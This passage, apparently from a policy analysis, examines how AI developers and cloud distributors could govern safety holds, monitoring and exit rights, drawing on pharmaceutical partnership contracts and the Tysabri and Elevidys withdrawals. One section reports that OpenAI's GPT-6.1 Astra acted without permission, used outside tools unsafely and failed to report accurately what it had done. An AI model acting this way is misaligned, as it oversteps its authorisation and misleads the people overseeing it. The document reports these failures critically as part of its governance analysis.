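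The most obvious remedy is a time limit. In the example, a ten-day limit cuts the distributor's leverage to $50 million. Reata and Kyowa Kirin, two other drug partners, gave their committee 30 days to agree, or seven if the matter was urgent. If the committee failed to agree, their executives had up to another 30 days to resolve the matter and had to talk at least once. A committee reviewing AI deployments could work faster because it can run many tests overnight, but it would need enough people available to read the results.

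How well a time limit works depends on what happens when it expires. If the model is then released automatically, the company that wants to launch can refuse to cooperate and wait, and the company that objects can do the same if the model is rejected automatically. The hold should instead continue for a short fixed period while an outside expert decides, an option discussed in a later section. Neither company would then gain by stalling, unless it wants the delay itself.

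The contract should also stop a company from raising the same objection repeatedly. *Disentangling Alliance Management Processes* (Walter, Lechner and Kellermanns, 2008) studied 106 organisations in alliances and found that alliances performed worse where decision-making was more recursive, meaning that it kept returning to earlier steps. The study measured alliance performance, not product safety, so it doesn't show that reconsidering a danger is a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to allow one hold per objection, and another only if there is new evidence.

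Requiring written reasons costs less than outside review but is less effective against bad faith. The company imposing the hold should describe the danger, attach the evidence and say which test or safeguard would lead it to lift the hold. The contract between Harmony and Bioprojet has a similar requirement. Harmony can decide to change the drug's pricing strategy, but must justify the change by a significant shift in the market. But every powerful AI model has some weakness, so a distributor that wants a discount can easily find a respectable reason for a hold.

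The research on careful procedure is also mixed. In 2008, Walter and his co-authors found no significant link between alliance performance and procedural rationality, which is roughly the habit of gathering and analysing information before deciding. Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) studied 103 high-technology alliances and concluded that it did matter, in combination with the politics around the decision. Written reasons may help more by informing people outside the committee. A services contract involving Nokia, available on Law Insider, lets independent directors and Nokia's board read the steering committee's minutes and expert reports at any time, even when there is no deadlock. With a similar right, OpenAI's directors would not have had to learn about the Indian test by chance.

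An independent reviewer could also deter abuse by examining each hold afterward and charging the company that placed it for the delay if it had no genuine safety reason. The charge must not apply just because the model turned out to be safe. In the two-reviewer model, about four out of five disagreements concern safe releases, so punishing every mistaken hold would punish most honest ones, and reviewers would soon stop objecting. The penalty should also be only financial. Even if a distributor used a hold to seek a discount, the danger may be real, and lifting the hold would expose users to it.

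Requiring unanimous approval becomes harder to defend as more companies join. If Anthropic and the three large clouds that sell Claude all had to approve each release, and each reviewer were as accurate as those in the original example, they would block about 31 of every 90 safe releases, compared with 17 when two companies decide. They would let through almost no dangerous releases, but three companies with competing models could each stop a launch everywhere. A more practical rule would let a distributor keep the model off its own platform immediately, but delay the launch elsewhere only for the few days an outside reviewer needs to judge whether the danger is serious.

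## How drug partners handle disagreements about safety

Many drug contracts let one company act alone on urgent safety questions to protect patients, without the ordinary committee vote. They also require both companies to share reports of side effects. If neither company acts, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial or take a drug off the market.

### Safety exceptions to the voting rules

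Ovid Therapeutics and a partner agreed, in a clause reproduced by Law Insider, that neither could substantially change a trial in their joint plan over the other's objection. If they disagree, the trial continues as designed. However, the company responsible for the trial can decide alone on changes that a regulator or ethics committee requires, or that are "reasonably necessary to protect patient safety".

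The exception in Ovid's clause takes time to apply, because the company with the final say gets it only after executives from both sides have failed to agree. During that delay, American regulations still let a trial's sponsor, the company legally responsible for it, remove an immediate danger to patients at once and notify the FDA afterwards. An AI contract that copied only Ovid's clause would lack this protection and leave users exposed while the executives negotiated.

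Under Inovio's agreement with Advaccine, Advaccine has the final say on most matters, but Inovio's executive can block any decision likely to put the product's safety or effectiveness at risk. The same veto covers decisions that threaten Inovio's technology or sales, so Inovio never has to show which concern it is acting on. An AI contract should separate safety grounds from commercial ones, since a distributor with a rival model would otherwise be able to block decisions for commercial reasons too.

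Under the 2019 contract between Roche and Sarepta for the gene therapy Elevidys, a joint steering committee decides by unanimous vote, but it has no control over recalls and withdrawals. Sarepta decides on those in the United States, and Roche decides everywhere else. Before Roche withdraws the drug in one of its countries, the companies must try to discuss the reasons, but "such discussions will not delay any action" that Roche reasonably believes it should take. Sarepta pays for the withdrawal if its breach of contract caused the problem. Otherwise, Roche pays.

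Each company can stop sales quickly in its own territory, but not in its partner's. For example, Sarepta can propose a withdrawal in Japan, and Roche can refuse. This is an acceptable risk because Japan's drug regulator could overrule Roche.

### Who reports what, and how fast

Drug companies call the monitoring of side effects pharmacovigilance. Partners usually cover it in a separate safety data agreement. Roche and Sarepta had to sign one before Roche began work on any trial. One example on Law Insider covers the "receipt, investigation, recordation, communication, and exchange" of reports, including reports of pregnancies. If international guidelines conflict with a country's reporting law, the local law prevails.

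The most important deadlines come from that law. The table combines American rules for trials with two deadlines from the Elevidys contract.

| Event | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused | Sponsor | FDA | 7 calendar days after receiving the information |
| Other serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | Sponsor | FDA and the trial's doctors | 15 calendar days after deciding that it qualifies |
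| Authority threatens to remove Elevidys from a market outside the US | Whichever partner hears first | The other partner | Immediately, and within 2 working days |
| Important letter to or from the European regulator | Roche | Sarepta | 10 working days |

The seven-day clock starts when the sponsor receives the information. A partner that held a report for a month could therefore delay the warning to the FDA without making the sponsor miss its deadline, so the safety data agreement needs its own, shorter deadline for passing reports between the companies. The 15-day clock starts only when the sponsor decides that an event qualifies, so the sponsor can gain time by deciding slowly. An AI contract should start every clock when a company receives the information.

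One company also keeps a worldwide database of all the reports. Sarepta owns the one for Elevidys, while the specimen agreement lets the joint development committee choose who keeps it. Without a single database, three similar deaths in three countries may each look like an isolated case to the local office. AI developers face the same problem when a model runs on several clouds and each distributor sees only its own customers. The developer could keep a shared record of incidents that describes each attack and its result but leaves out the customers' prompts.

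Some alliances add a joint safety committee, where both companies' drug safety staff compare reports and agree on warnings. Roche and Sarepta's contract creates joint committees for development, manufacturing, sales and patents, but none for safety. The companies may have set one up in their separate safety agreement.

These duties can continue after the partnership ends. Another filed contract, in Law Insider's *Pharmacovigilance obligations*, requires the licensee to maintain its safety systems until it has met any obligations that survive termination. An AI distributor may likewise discover misuse in its records after it stops selling the model, and should still have to report it.

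### Independent monitors who see the data first

In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it can also hide harm. If 12 people in a trial of older patients have heart attacks, nobody can tell whether the drug is responsible without counting how many of them were taking it. A data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts, can make that count while the trial is still running.

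The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how a data monitoring committee should work. It would replace guidance from 2006 but is not yet in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. The sponsor usually appoints the members, sometimes through a steering committee for the trial. They include a statistician and doctors who know the disease. The sponsor pays them for this work, but they should have no other continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment.

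An independent statistician prepares the comparison and presents it to the members in a closed session. The sponsor's representatives can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but should not see results by treatment group, even if the groups are labelled only A and B.

The committee needs to see benefits as well as harms, because a risk that is unacceptable in a headache pill may be worth taking to prevent a stroke. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* explains that American and European regulators both advise this. In practice, many committees receive the benefit data only if they ask, and the sponsor learns from the request that the committee has found a safety problem. An AI monitor should also receive complete data by default, because requesting a distributor's records on one kind of attack would reveal what it suspected.

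After each review, the committee can recommend continuing the trial, changing it, pausing it or stopping it. It usually needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than for success, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a safe AI model faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Monitors and companies should therefore agree before testing which results justify a hold and which call only for a repeat test.

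The sponsor makes the final decision, but it has good reasons to follow the committee. It has not seen the comparison between treatment groups, so it would be overruling people who know more. It must also investigate whether it has to report the finding behind a safety recommendation to the FDA. The FDA asks to be told about every safety recommendation, even when the law does not require a report, and can request the committee's records after the trial ends. A sponsor that ignored a warning would have to explain itself if a patient later died. OpenAI's advice against the Indian test of GPT-4 had no similar support, and Microsoft could disregard it with few consequences.

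American rules require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness. The FDA acknowledges that a committee may be of little use in a trial that ends before the members can meet. For short trials that still need close oversight, it suggests planned pauses before each increase in dose. This approach suits AI well, since a developer could release a model to 1,000 users, then 50,000, then everyone, with a monitor reviewing the results before each step.

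### Tysabri, 2005

Biogen and Elan began developing Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, under their 2000 *Antegren Development and Marketing Collaboration Agreement*. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later, two patients in clinical trials were found to have signs of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain disease.

On 28 February 2005, Biogen Idec and Elan (2005) announced that they had stopped supplying the drug and suspended dosing in every trial. They also told doctors to stop giving it. At that point they knew of one confirmed death and one suspected case among about 3,000 trial patients. They consulted the FDA, which could have suspended the drug's licence but did not need to. Three days later, Biogen Idec and Elan (2005) reported that the suspected case had been confirmed.

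When the companies stopped, Biogen's shares fell 42.6% and Elan's 70.3%, according to BioWorld. It is encouraging that they acted together on so little evidence, despite the financial risk. But it is not clear from their joint announcement whether one of them had wanted to wait, or how hard the FDA had pressed them.

Both patients had also been taking Avonex, another Biogen drug, so the companies could reasonably have suspected the combination and stopped only that. A few weeks later they disclosed a third case, in a patient who had died in December 2003 and whose doctors had diagnosed a brain tumour. That patient had not taken Avonex, so stopping only the combination would have left other patients at risk.

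The misdiagnosis also shows that a safety database can record every death and still be little help if a crucial case is filed under the wrong heading. AI companies could make the same mistake by recording a successful jailbreak as ordinary misuse, so staff should be able to search old incidents again whenever they discover a new type of attack.

Biogen and Elan then had specialists look for PML in patients who had taken the drug. One part of the review covered 88% of more than 1,500 eligible patients with Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis, Pharmaceutical Business Review reported. The total remained at three confirmed cases, two of them fatal. The companies applied to bring Tysabri back, and in June 2006 the FDA agreed, but restricted who could prescribe and receive it.

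The risk remained, and the European Medicines Agency (2008) received reports of two more cases in July 2008. Regulators had accepted a known danger because the drug helped people with a serious disease, and the restrictions made that danger easier to manage. The companies continued to develop and sell Tysabri together until Biogen agreed to buy out Elan under their *Asset Purchase Agreement* (Biogen Idec and Elan, 2013).

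### Elevidys, 2025

Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys and limits their average life expectancy to 28 years. Patients receive one infusion, which doctors cannot reverse. Sarepta developed the treatment and sells it in the United States. Roche paid $750 million in cash and bought $400 million of Sarepta's shares for the rights everywhere else (Roche, 2019).

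Two teenagers died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, according to BioPharma Dive. Both had lost the ability to walk. On 15 June 2025 Roche restricted the treatment for such patients, in trials and on the market. A third patient, a 51-year-old, died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy. Sarepta (2025) said it had told the FDA on 20 June that this patient's condition was life-threatening, and had reported the death on 3 July.

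The FDA, Sarepta and Roche then moved at different times.

| Date in July 2025 | Regulators | Sarepta, in the US | Roche, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | FDA asks Sarepta to stop all shipments | Refuses, and keeps supplying patients who can walk | Has not yet paused |
| 21–22 | FDA's request stands | Announces a pause on all shipments, effective at the end of 22 July | Starts to pause new orders in countries that rely on the FDA's approval |
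| 25 | European experts advise against approving Elevidys | Still paused | Pause continues while it consults other regulators |
| 28–29 | FDA recommends resuming for patients who can walk | Can resume for those patients | Has paused in all its territories, but is ready to resume for those patients |

The FDA's request was informal, and Sarepta was legally free to refuse it. But on the same day, the FDA put several of the company's other trials on hold and revoked a designation for its gene therapy technology. Sarepta gave in three days later. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company wanted to preserve its working relationship with the regulator. An informal request was enough because the FDA can suspend the licence for a treatment like Elevidys if it endangers health, and it decides whether a company's next products reach the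 market.

It had no such power over Roche's sales abroad, where the decision belonged to Roche under the contract and to local regulators under the law. Roche first paused distribution in countries that had based their approval on the FDA's. The pause did not initially apply in Brazil and Japan because they had made their own assessments, according to Fierce Pharma's *Roche halts Elevidys distribution in some countries, following Sarepta's lead in US*. Blum (2025), writing to patient groups on Roche's behalf, said the company then consulted other regulators and extended the pause to all its territories. European regulators separately asked for a halt to three trials (listed in Duchenne UK, 2025), and Roche also paused dosing in one of them outside Europe.

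For several days, a boy's access to Elevidys depended on where he lived, although the drug and the evidence were the same everywhere. Neither company appears to have broken the contract, which was designed to let them act separately.

Both companies argued that the treatment was still worthwhile for patients who could walk. Roche (2025) reported no treatment-related deaths among about 760 of them. This evidence is useful but limited, because the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 250, at 95% confidence. Tysabri's trials found about one case of PML per 1,000 patients, and a risk that size would produce no cases among 760 people 47% of the time.

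The benefits of Elevidys were also uncertain, because it had missed the main goal of its largest trial after one year, though Roche pointed to improvements on other measures. A pause still hurt families with few alternatives. Roche's restriction in June was a sensible compromise because it stopped treatment for the group in which patients had died. An AI company could similarly suspend one tool or one group of users, but only if it had enough data on the uses it allowed to continue.

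### What the regulator contributes

Drug law makes a company responsible for each trial and each product on the market. That company needs approval before it can sell, must report harm by fixed deadlines and can lose its licence. The Elevidys contract builds on this by identifying the "Regulatory Responsible Party" in each country and letting that company decide on recalls.

An AI developer in the United States needs no comparable licence to launch a model, though AI law imposes other duties, which a later section covers. The Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but Anthropic and Amazon could not have planned their contract around that order as drug companies plan theirs around the FDA.

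A contract can also name a responsible company, but if both partners want to continue with a dangerous launch, they can waive the clause or ignore it. A voting rule can't replace outside pressure in that case either. Sarepta and Roche both wanted to keep treating patients who could walk, and they stopped because of regulators.

Drug law also defines which reactions are serious, such as those that cause death, a hospital stay or lasting disability, so partners rarely need to negotiate the term. AI companies have to write their own definition of "serious" and will probably disagree over the first difficult case, as Amazon and Anthropic did over the Fable 5 jailbreak.

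### What AI companies can still use

Reporting deadlines work without a regulator because each company can check the other's records and claim an agreed sum for a late report. Deadlines for AI must be much shorter than those for drugs. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its launch, so a seven-day deadline would have expired after the crisis. A distributor could send a brief warning within hours and the full evidence later.

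A one-sided right to stop also works, because a company can enforce it on the computers it controls. The rule that talks must not delay action is worth copying. The Elevidys case suggests that a company should also tell the developer immediately when it stops a model for safety reasons, and that the developer should tell its other distributors the same day. Otherwise, a pause by Amazon would protect only Amazon's customers.

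Independent monitors can work if the contract guarantees them the data. The FDA suggests that one committee can sometimes oversee several related trials. Similarly, one independent monitor could receive reports from every cloud provider that sells the same AI model, and spot patterns without passing one distributor's secrets to another. The developer and the distributors should appoint the monitor together, because distributors would have little trust in one chosen only by the developer.

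The monitor's advice would carry less weight than it does in a drug trial, where a regulator may read it. The contract can partly make up for this by requiring that each warning go directly to both companies' boards and be answered in writing before launch. The boards could still approve a bad launch, but there would be a record that they had been warned.

One term of the Elevidys contract could do harm if AI companies copied it. It lets each partner send an observer to the other's important meetings with regulators, but the observer may not discuss the meeting with another authority unless the law requires it or the partner agrees. Drug companies have broad legal duties to report harm, so the legal exception keeps regulators informed. AI companies have fewer such duties, so the same wording could stop a distributor from warning a government about a dangerous model. An AI contract should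 expressly allow either company to report a safety problem to the authorities without its partner's permission.

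## Rights to suspend or end the partnership

Roche and Sarepta paused sales of Elevidys in July 2025 without ending their partnership. Roche kept its licence, and sales could resume without a new deal. A pause would not have been enough if one partner had lost all trust in the other, or if the treatment had proved to have no safe use. A contract needs exit rights for both situations, and a partner will take those rights seriously only if it believes the other company could afford to use them.

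Companies tend to neglect planning for the end of a partnership. Gulati, Sytch and Mehrotra (2008) cited estimates that up to half of alliances fail, yet many of the managers they interviewed admitted that exit planning was often careless or missing.

### Four exit rights

A suspension right pauses deployment while the contract continues. Termination for cause ends the contract because the partner has seriously breached it, usually after the partner has had a chance to fix the breach. Termination at will requires notice but no reason. Termination for safety ends the contract, or the licence for one model, because the model has proved too dangerous, even if both companies have kept to the contract.

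A right to terminate for safety covers cases where a model proves dangerous but the developer has not breached the contract. Suppose that six months after launch, researchers find that a model can give serious help with a biological weapon. The developer ran every test it agreed to, so the distributor cannot claim a breach. The distributor could leave at will, but it might have to give 90 days' notice.

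The contract should also settle what happens to the licence, the data and the customers in each case. The table gives one workable set of terms for a distributor that runs the developer's model on its own servers.

| Right | Licence | Data | Existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Continues, but the distributor may not run the suspended model for customers | Both companies keep their records and go on sharing safety reports | Move to an earlier approved model until the suspension ends |
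| Termination for cause | Ends, and the distributor deletes the weights | The distributor hands over its incident records before deleting anything | Have a few months to move, unless the breach makes further use dangerous |
| Termination at will | Ends with the notice period | As for termination for cause | Keep the service during the notice period |
| Termination for safety | Ends at once for the dangerous model, but not for others | Both companies preserve everything about the danger, and the developer warns its other distributors | Lose the model at once, with help to move to another |

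A standard clause requiring the distributor to delete everything could destroy evidence of what went wrong, so the distributor should keep whatever an investigation needs. Customers who have fine-tuned the model cannot take its weights with them, but they should get back their training examples and test results so they can repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

### How a right to leave can discipline a partner

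*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2008) models when a right to end a partnership improves the other side's behaviour. In the model, a financing firm, typically a large drug company, pays a small research firm to look for a drug. The research firm can divert effort from the agreed work to projects that help its own reputation and future business. This temptation is common, since the research firms in the paper's data had signed an average of 6.4 other research agreements in the previous three years.

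If the companies can list the exact experiments in advance, an ordinary contract solves the problem of the research firm diverting effort. Otherwise, the financing firm may see the diversion but be unable to prove it to a judge. Lerner and Malmendier's solution is to let the financing firm see the research and then, if it chooses, end the partnership without giving a reason. If it continues, it gets the rights to the intended drug and makes an agreed payment. If it leaves, it also takes the broad rights, which cover the research firm's side discoveries.

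| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N_high, N_low | Value of the intended drug after the agreed work, or after diverted effort | 100, 40 |
| B_high, B_low | Value to the research firm of its other discoveries and reputation after diverted effort, or after the agreed work | 50, 15 |
| α | Share of the drug's value that the financing firm keeps if it leaves | 0.5 |
| ε | Share of the side discoveries' value that the financing firm can use if it takes them over | 0.2 |
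| p | Extra amount that the financing firm pays for continuing instead of leaving | To be found |

The option works if

(1 − α)N_low − εB_high ≤ p < (1 − α)N_high − εB_low

The left side is what the financing firm gains, before the payment, by staying with a partner that diverted effort. Staying saves the part of the drug's value that leaving would destroy, but gives up the side discoveries. If the payment is at least as large as this gain, the firm prefers to leave. The right side is the same calculation for a partner that did the agreed work, where the payment must be small enough that the firm stays.

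In the example, the lower limit is 0.5 × 40 − 0.2 × 50 = 10 and the upper limit is 0.5 × 100 − 0.2 × 15 = 47. The next table shows the outcomes of a payment of 20 with nothing paid on leaving. It excludes the initial research funding, which the financing firm has already spent.

| Research firm's choice | Financing firm gets by staying | Financing firm gets by leaving | Research firm ends up with |
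|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed work | 80 | 53 | 35 |
| Diverted effort | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The financing firm stays if the research firm does the agreed work and leaves if it diverts effort, so the research firm does the agreed work. With a payment of only 5, the financing firm would get 35 by staying with a partner that had diverted effort and 30 by leaving, so it would stay, and the research firm could divert effort safely. With a payment of 50, the financing firm would leave even an honest partner to seize its side discoveries. The payment therefore has to be large enough that the financing firm would leave a partner that diverted effort, but small enough that it would stay with one that did the agreed work.

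The lowest payment is 10, which leaves the financing firm with 90. It would have 40 under a contract with no exit right, and 100 if a court could enforce the agreed work directly. A research firm with enough cash can instead promise to pay when the partnership ends. In this example, it would promise at least 10 and less than 47, and the financing firm would not need to pay extra for continuing. Large AI companies could use this second version by setting aside money that a partner forfeits if its conduct ends the contract.

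### The evidence from 580 agreements

Lerner and Malmendier tested the theory on 580 biotechnology research agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. They treated research as hard to specify if the agreement named no lead product. This was true of 37% of the agreements and unclear for another 11%.

Nearly all the agreements (97%) contained some right to terminate, and 39% let the financing firm leave unconditionally. Only 11% of agreements both let it leave unconditionally and gave it broad rights when it left. These terms appeared together in 15% of agreements without a specified lead product and 9% of the others. After Lerner and Malmendier controlled for differences such as the date and the research firm's finances, agreements without a lead product had 97% higher odds of containing both terms.

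Termination rights without the transfer of broad rights were not significantly more common when the research was hard to specify. This supports the theory that a research firm behaves well because it fears losing its side discoveries as well as its partner.

The effect is clear, but 85% of the agreements without a lead product still did not use the combination. Lerner and Malmendier could not rule out bargaining power as an explanation, since a research firm with no product may have to accept harsher terms. They also studied the terms of contracts, so their results do not show that those terms improved anyone's behavior.

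The model is about diverted research money, so it applies to safety only by analogy. The analogy fits reasonably well when one company's carelessness hurts the other, but it fails when skipping safety work benefits both. Suppose that diverted effort made the product worth 120 to the financing firm instead of 40, because it reached the market sooner. The payment would then have to be at least 50 (0.5 × 120 − 0.2 × 50) and less than 47, so no payment would make the financing firm leave a careless partner and stay with a careful one.

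The model also assumes that the financing firm can see what its partner did. A developer that cannot see a distributor's traffic will not know when to use its exit right, even if that right is well drafted.

AI companies can still borrow the idea that the departing partner should take something useful with it. A distributor that leaves because the developer broke the safety rules could keep the right to run the last approved model for existing customers for six months. This would protect customers and make its threat to leave more believable. The distributor should pay the usual fees during that time. Otherwise, it might look for an excuse to leave and get the model cheaply.

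### Amgen, Novartis and Aimovig

A company that terminates for cause may have to prove the cause. Lerner and Malmendier classified a right to terminate for breach as unconditional, because in practice a company can declare a breach, end the agreement and leave its partner to sue. The dispute over the migraine drug Aimovig suggests that this approach works badly when the partner sues at once.

Amgen and Novartis developed and sold Aimovig together. In 2015 Sandoz, another company in the Novartis group, agreed to manufacture a competing drug for Alder BioPharmaceuticals. According to Citeline's *No More Deal?*, Novartis told Amgen only in 2018. Amgen gave notice on 2 April 2019 that it was ending the partnership for material breach. Novartis replied that it had not significantly breached the agreements, because Alder's product was not a true competitor (Axios, 2019).

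Amgen and Novartis both had a lot of money at stake in the migraine drug Aimovig. Novartis put its investment at $870 million or more, according to BioSpace's *What a Headache! Amgen and Novartis Duel Over Migraine Drug Aimovig*, and some analysts expected American sales to approach $2 billion a year by 2025. The companies sued each other on the same day. Novartis (2019) announced that its agreements with Amgen would stay in force until a court made a final decision to end them.

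Amgen and Novartis settled on 31 January 2022, almost three years after Amgen's notice and before any court had decided the dispute. Amgen (2022) told investors that the companies had ended their American agreement and that Amgen had stopped paying Novartis royalties on American sales of Aimovig. Novartis kept the sole right to sell the drug outside the United States and Japan, and the companies continued to share development costs worldwide. They had already disbanded their joint American teams in June 2021, but the joint steering committee continued with a smaller role in the United States.

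The settlement was a sensible division, and it shows that partners can end one part of an alliance and keep the rest. But a developer may release several generations of models in three years, so a dispute over termination for cause in an AI contract could continue long after the dangerous model had become obsolete. The companies can shorten such disputes by listing the breaches that count as serious, such as deploying a model after the committee has refused it, and by using the faster forms of dispute resolution covered in the next section.

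A sister company caused the dispute through a contract signed in the year the partnership began, which is another reason to make an AI distributor responsible for its affiliates' conduct.

### Whether AI companies can afford to leave

Anthropic's share offering documents give a rare view of a developer's ties to its distributors. The three clouds that sell Claude also supply the computers Anthropic needs to train and run it, and Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum amount with each, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the exit terms in the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums from an amended version, which raised Google's minimum from about $114.5 billion.

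| Supplier | Commitment | End date in the October filing | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | The same, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
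| SpaceXAI, which does not appear among Claude's three cloud distributors | Up to $120.5 billion | During 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Amazon the $110 billion whether or not Amazon sells Claude, so ending the resale agreement would not by itself increase what Anthropic owes. It would make the debt harder to pay by reducing Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces, which brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $43 million a day.

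The commitments also weaken Anthropic's threat to take its computing business elsewhere, which might have been its best. If Amazon skipped a safety review, it would break the review agreement but probably not the computing contract, unless the companies had linked the two. Linking them would give the committee enormous power, but the threat would be hard to believe because neither company would let a $110 billion contract collapse over a two-week test in a travel app.

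Future financing also depends on the relationship. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion, some of which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic has comfortably met such targets so far, but a long suspension on a large cloud could make them harder to reach. Shareholder votes are a smaller concern because, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of nonvoting shares.

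Ending the partnership would also hurt the cloud providers. They own shares in Anthropic and use its models themselves, so Amazon, for example, would damage its own investment by dropping Claude. This mutual dependence can protect a partner that breaks minor rules, as with Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022.

Non-exclusive licences have the opposite effect. OpenAI can sell through Amazon if it falls out with Microsoft, and Microsoft can sell Claude. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, better alternatives make it cheaper to threaten to leave. If the financing firm in the example could keep 80% of the drug's value instead of 50%, the lower limit on the payment would fall from 10 to −2, so the firm would not have to pay extra to make its threat believable. But non-exclusive licences may also give alternatives to the partner it leaves, which makes leaving a lighter punishment.

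Customers add to the uncertainty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. If Claude disappeared from Bedrock for a month, Amazon would lose some customers to other clouds that offer Claude, and Anthropic would lose others, perhaps permanently, to rival models on Bedrock.

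If either company can leave at will, it can punish a dishonest partner, but it can also threaten to leave an honest one when that partner has most to lose. Most alliance contracts restrict exit to prevent such threats, which leaves each partner more exposed to the other. A committee on which both have equal power offers some protection, because a company that cannot leave can still block decisions. Anthropic's cloud contracts also restrict exit in this way, but there is no public sign of an accompanying joint committee.

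Ending the partnership is therefore a credible response to a catastrophe or repeated serious breaches, but not to one skipped review, as Microsoft's test in India showed.

### OpenAI's halted launch in September 2026

Stopping a model is much easier before customers have it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

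*GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of how well it follows people's wishes. Jain said the model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that the model could fail to report accurately what it had done.

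The halt left a gap in Microsoft's product range, but its customers lost nothing they already had. Microsoft had begun offering GPT-6 Astra through a limited-access programme on 3 September (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added the model to its coding assistant the next day (GitHub, 2026). The model stayed on sale after the halt, and an October summary of Microsoft's catalogue listed it as generally available (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

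Microsoft also had a new model to sell almost at once. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, reached GitHub's assistant on 17 November (GitHub, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available*, 2026) and Microsoft's Copilot three days later (Microsoft, *Available today*, 2026). Distributors waited about seven weeks for a better top model. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was far more disruptive because people were already using the model.

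It is unclear whether OpenAI consulted Microsoft before halting the rollout, or whether their joint safety board saw the test results. OpenAI did not need anyone's agreement, since a developer can always decline to release its own model. It deserves credit for halting the rollout on the eve of its annual developer conference. But outsiders had no say in the decision, and would have had none if OpenAI had gone ahead. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

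In a halt like this, a review contract could also require the developer to share the failed tests with its distributors, because the older model they still sell may have a milder form of the same fault. It could require distributors to stop using any preview copies they hold, except for safety tests that the committee has approved. Microsoft's test in India involved an unreleased model, so a halt that covers only public launches would leave out the kind of copies that caused trouble before.

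### Suspension as the main sanction

Suspension has clear advantages over termination. A company that controls the servers can suspend a deployment in minutes, without first proving a breach, and restore it if the alarm was false. The contract stays in force, so the committee continues to meet and both companies must still report incidents. Termination can end that cooperation when the companies most need each other's records.

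The main argument against suspension is the harm to users. A hospital may have built a model into its record system, and a software company may have agents halfway through a job. Even planned withdrawals leave customers with work to do. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 models due to leave Microsoft's catalogue in eight weeks, 20 of them with no listed replacement. A safety suspension may give customers only an hour's notice, while a planned withdrawal gives them a date to plan around.

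The companies can justify suspending a model on much weaker evidence if an older model can replace it. Suppose that suspending a model for ten days costs its users $20 million in lost work, and that leaving a real danger in place for those ten days would cause $1 billion of harm. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2%. If an older model can do 80% of the work, the suspension costs only $4 million, and the threshold falls to 0.4%. The contract should therefore require the distributor to keep an earlier approved model ready to run, and to test the switch before launch.

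The companies should also distinguish between suspending a model to protect people and suspending it to punish a partner. If a live model is dangerous, they have to stop it, however much that disrupts its users. If a distributor merely skipped a review and the model turned out to be safe, withdrawing it would punish customers for what the distributor did. The developer can instead delay the distributor's access to the next model. The September halt suggests that customers can manage without a new model for several weeks, as long as the old one keeps working.

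A delay can also be long enough to deter an unapproved launch. In the earlier example, such a launch was worth $2 million to a distributor, and the developer had a one-in-four chance of discovering it. If each week without the newest model costs the distributor $3 million, a four-week delay costs it $12 million, or $3 million on average given the chance of discovery. The developer would lose four weeks of sales through one channel, but the threat is far more believable than a threat to end the partnership. The delay should not apply to security fixes or better safeguards, because users would bear the risk.

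Suspension works less well against a developer, because customers can often get the same model elsewhere. A distributor with a rival product might even welcome an excuse to suspend. The contract therefore still needs the rule that sends a refusal to the developer's own safety committee.

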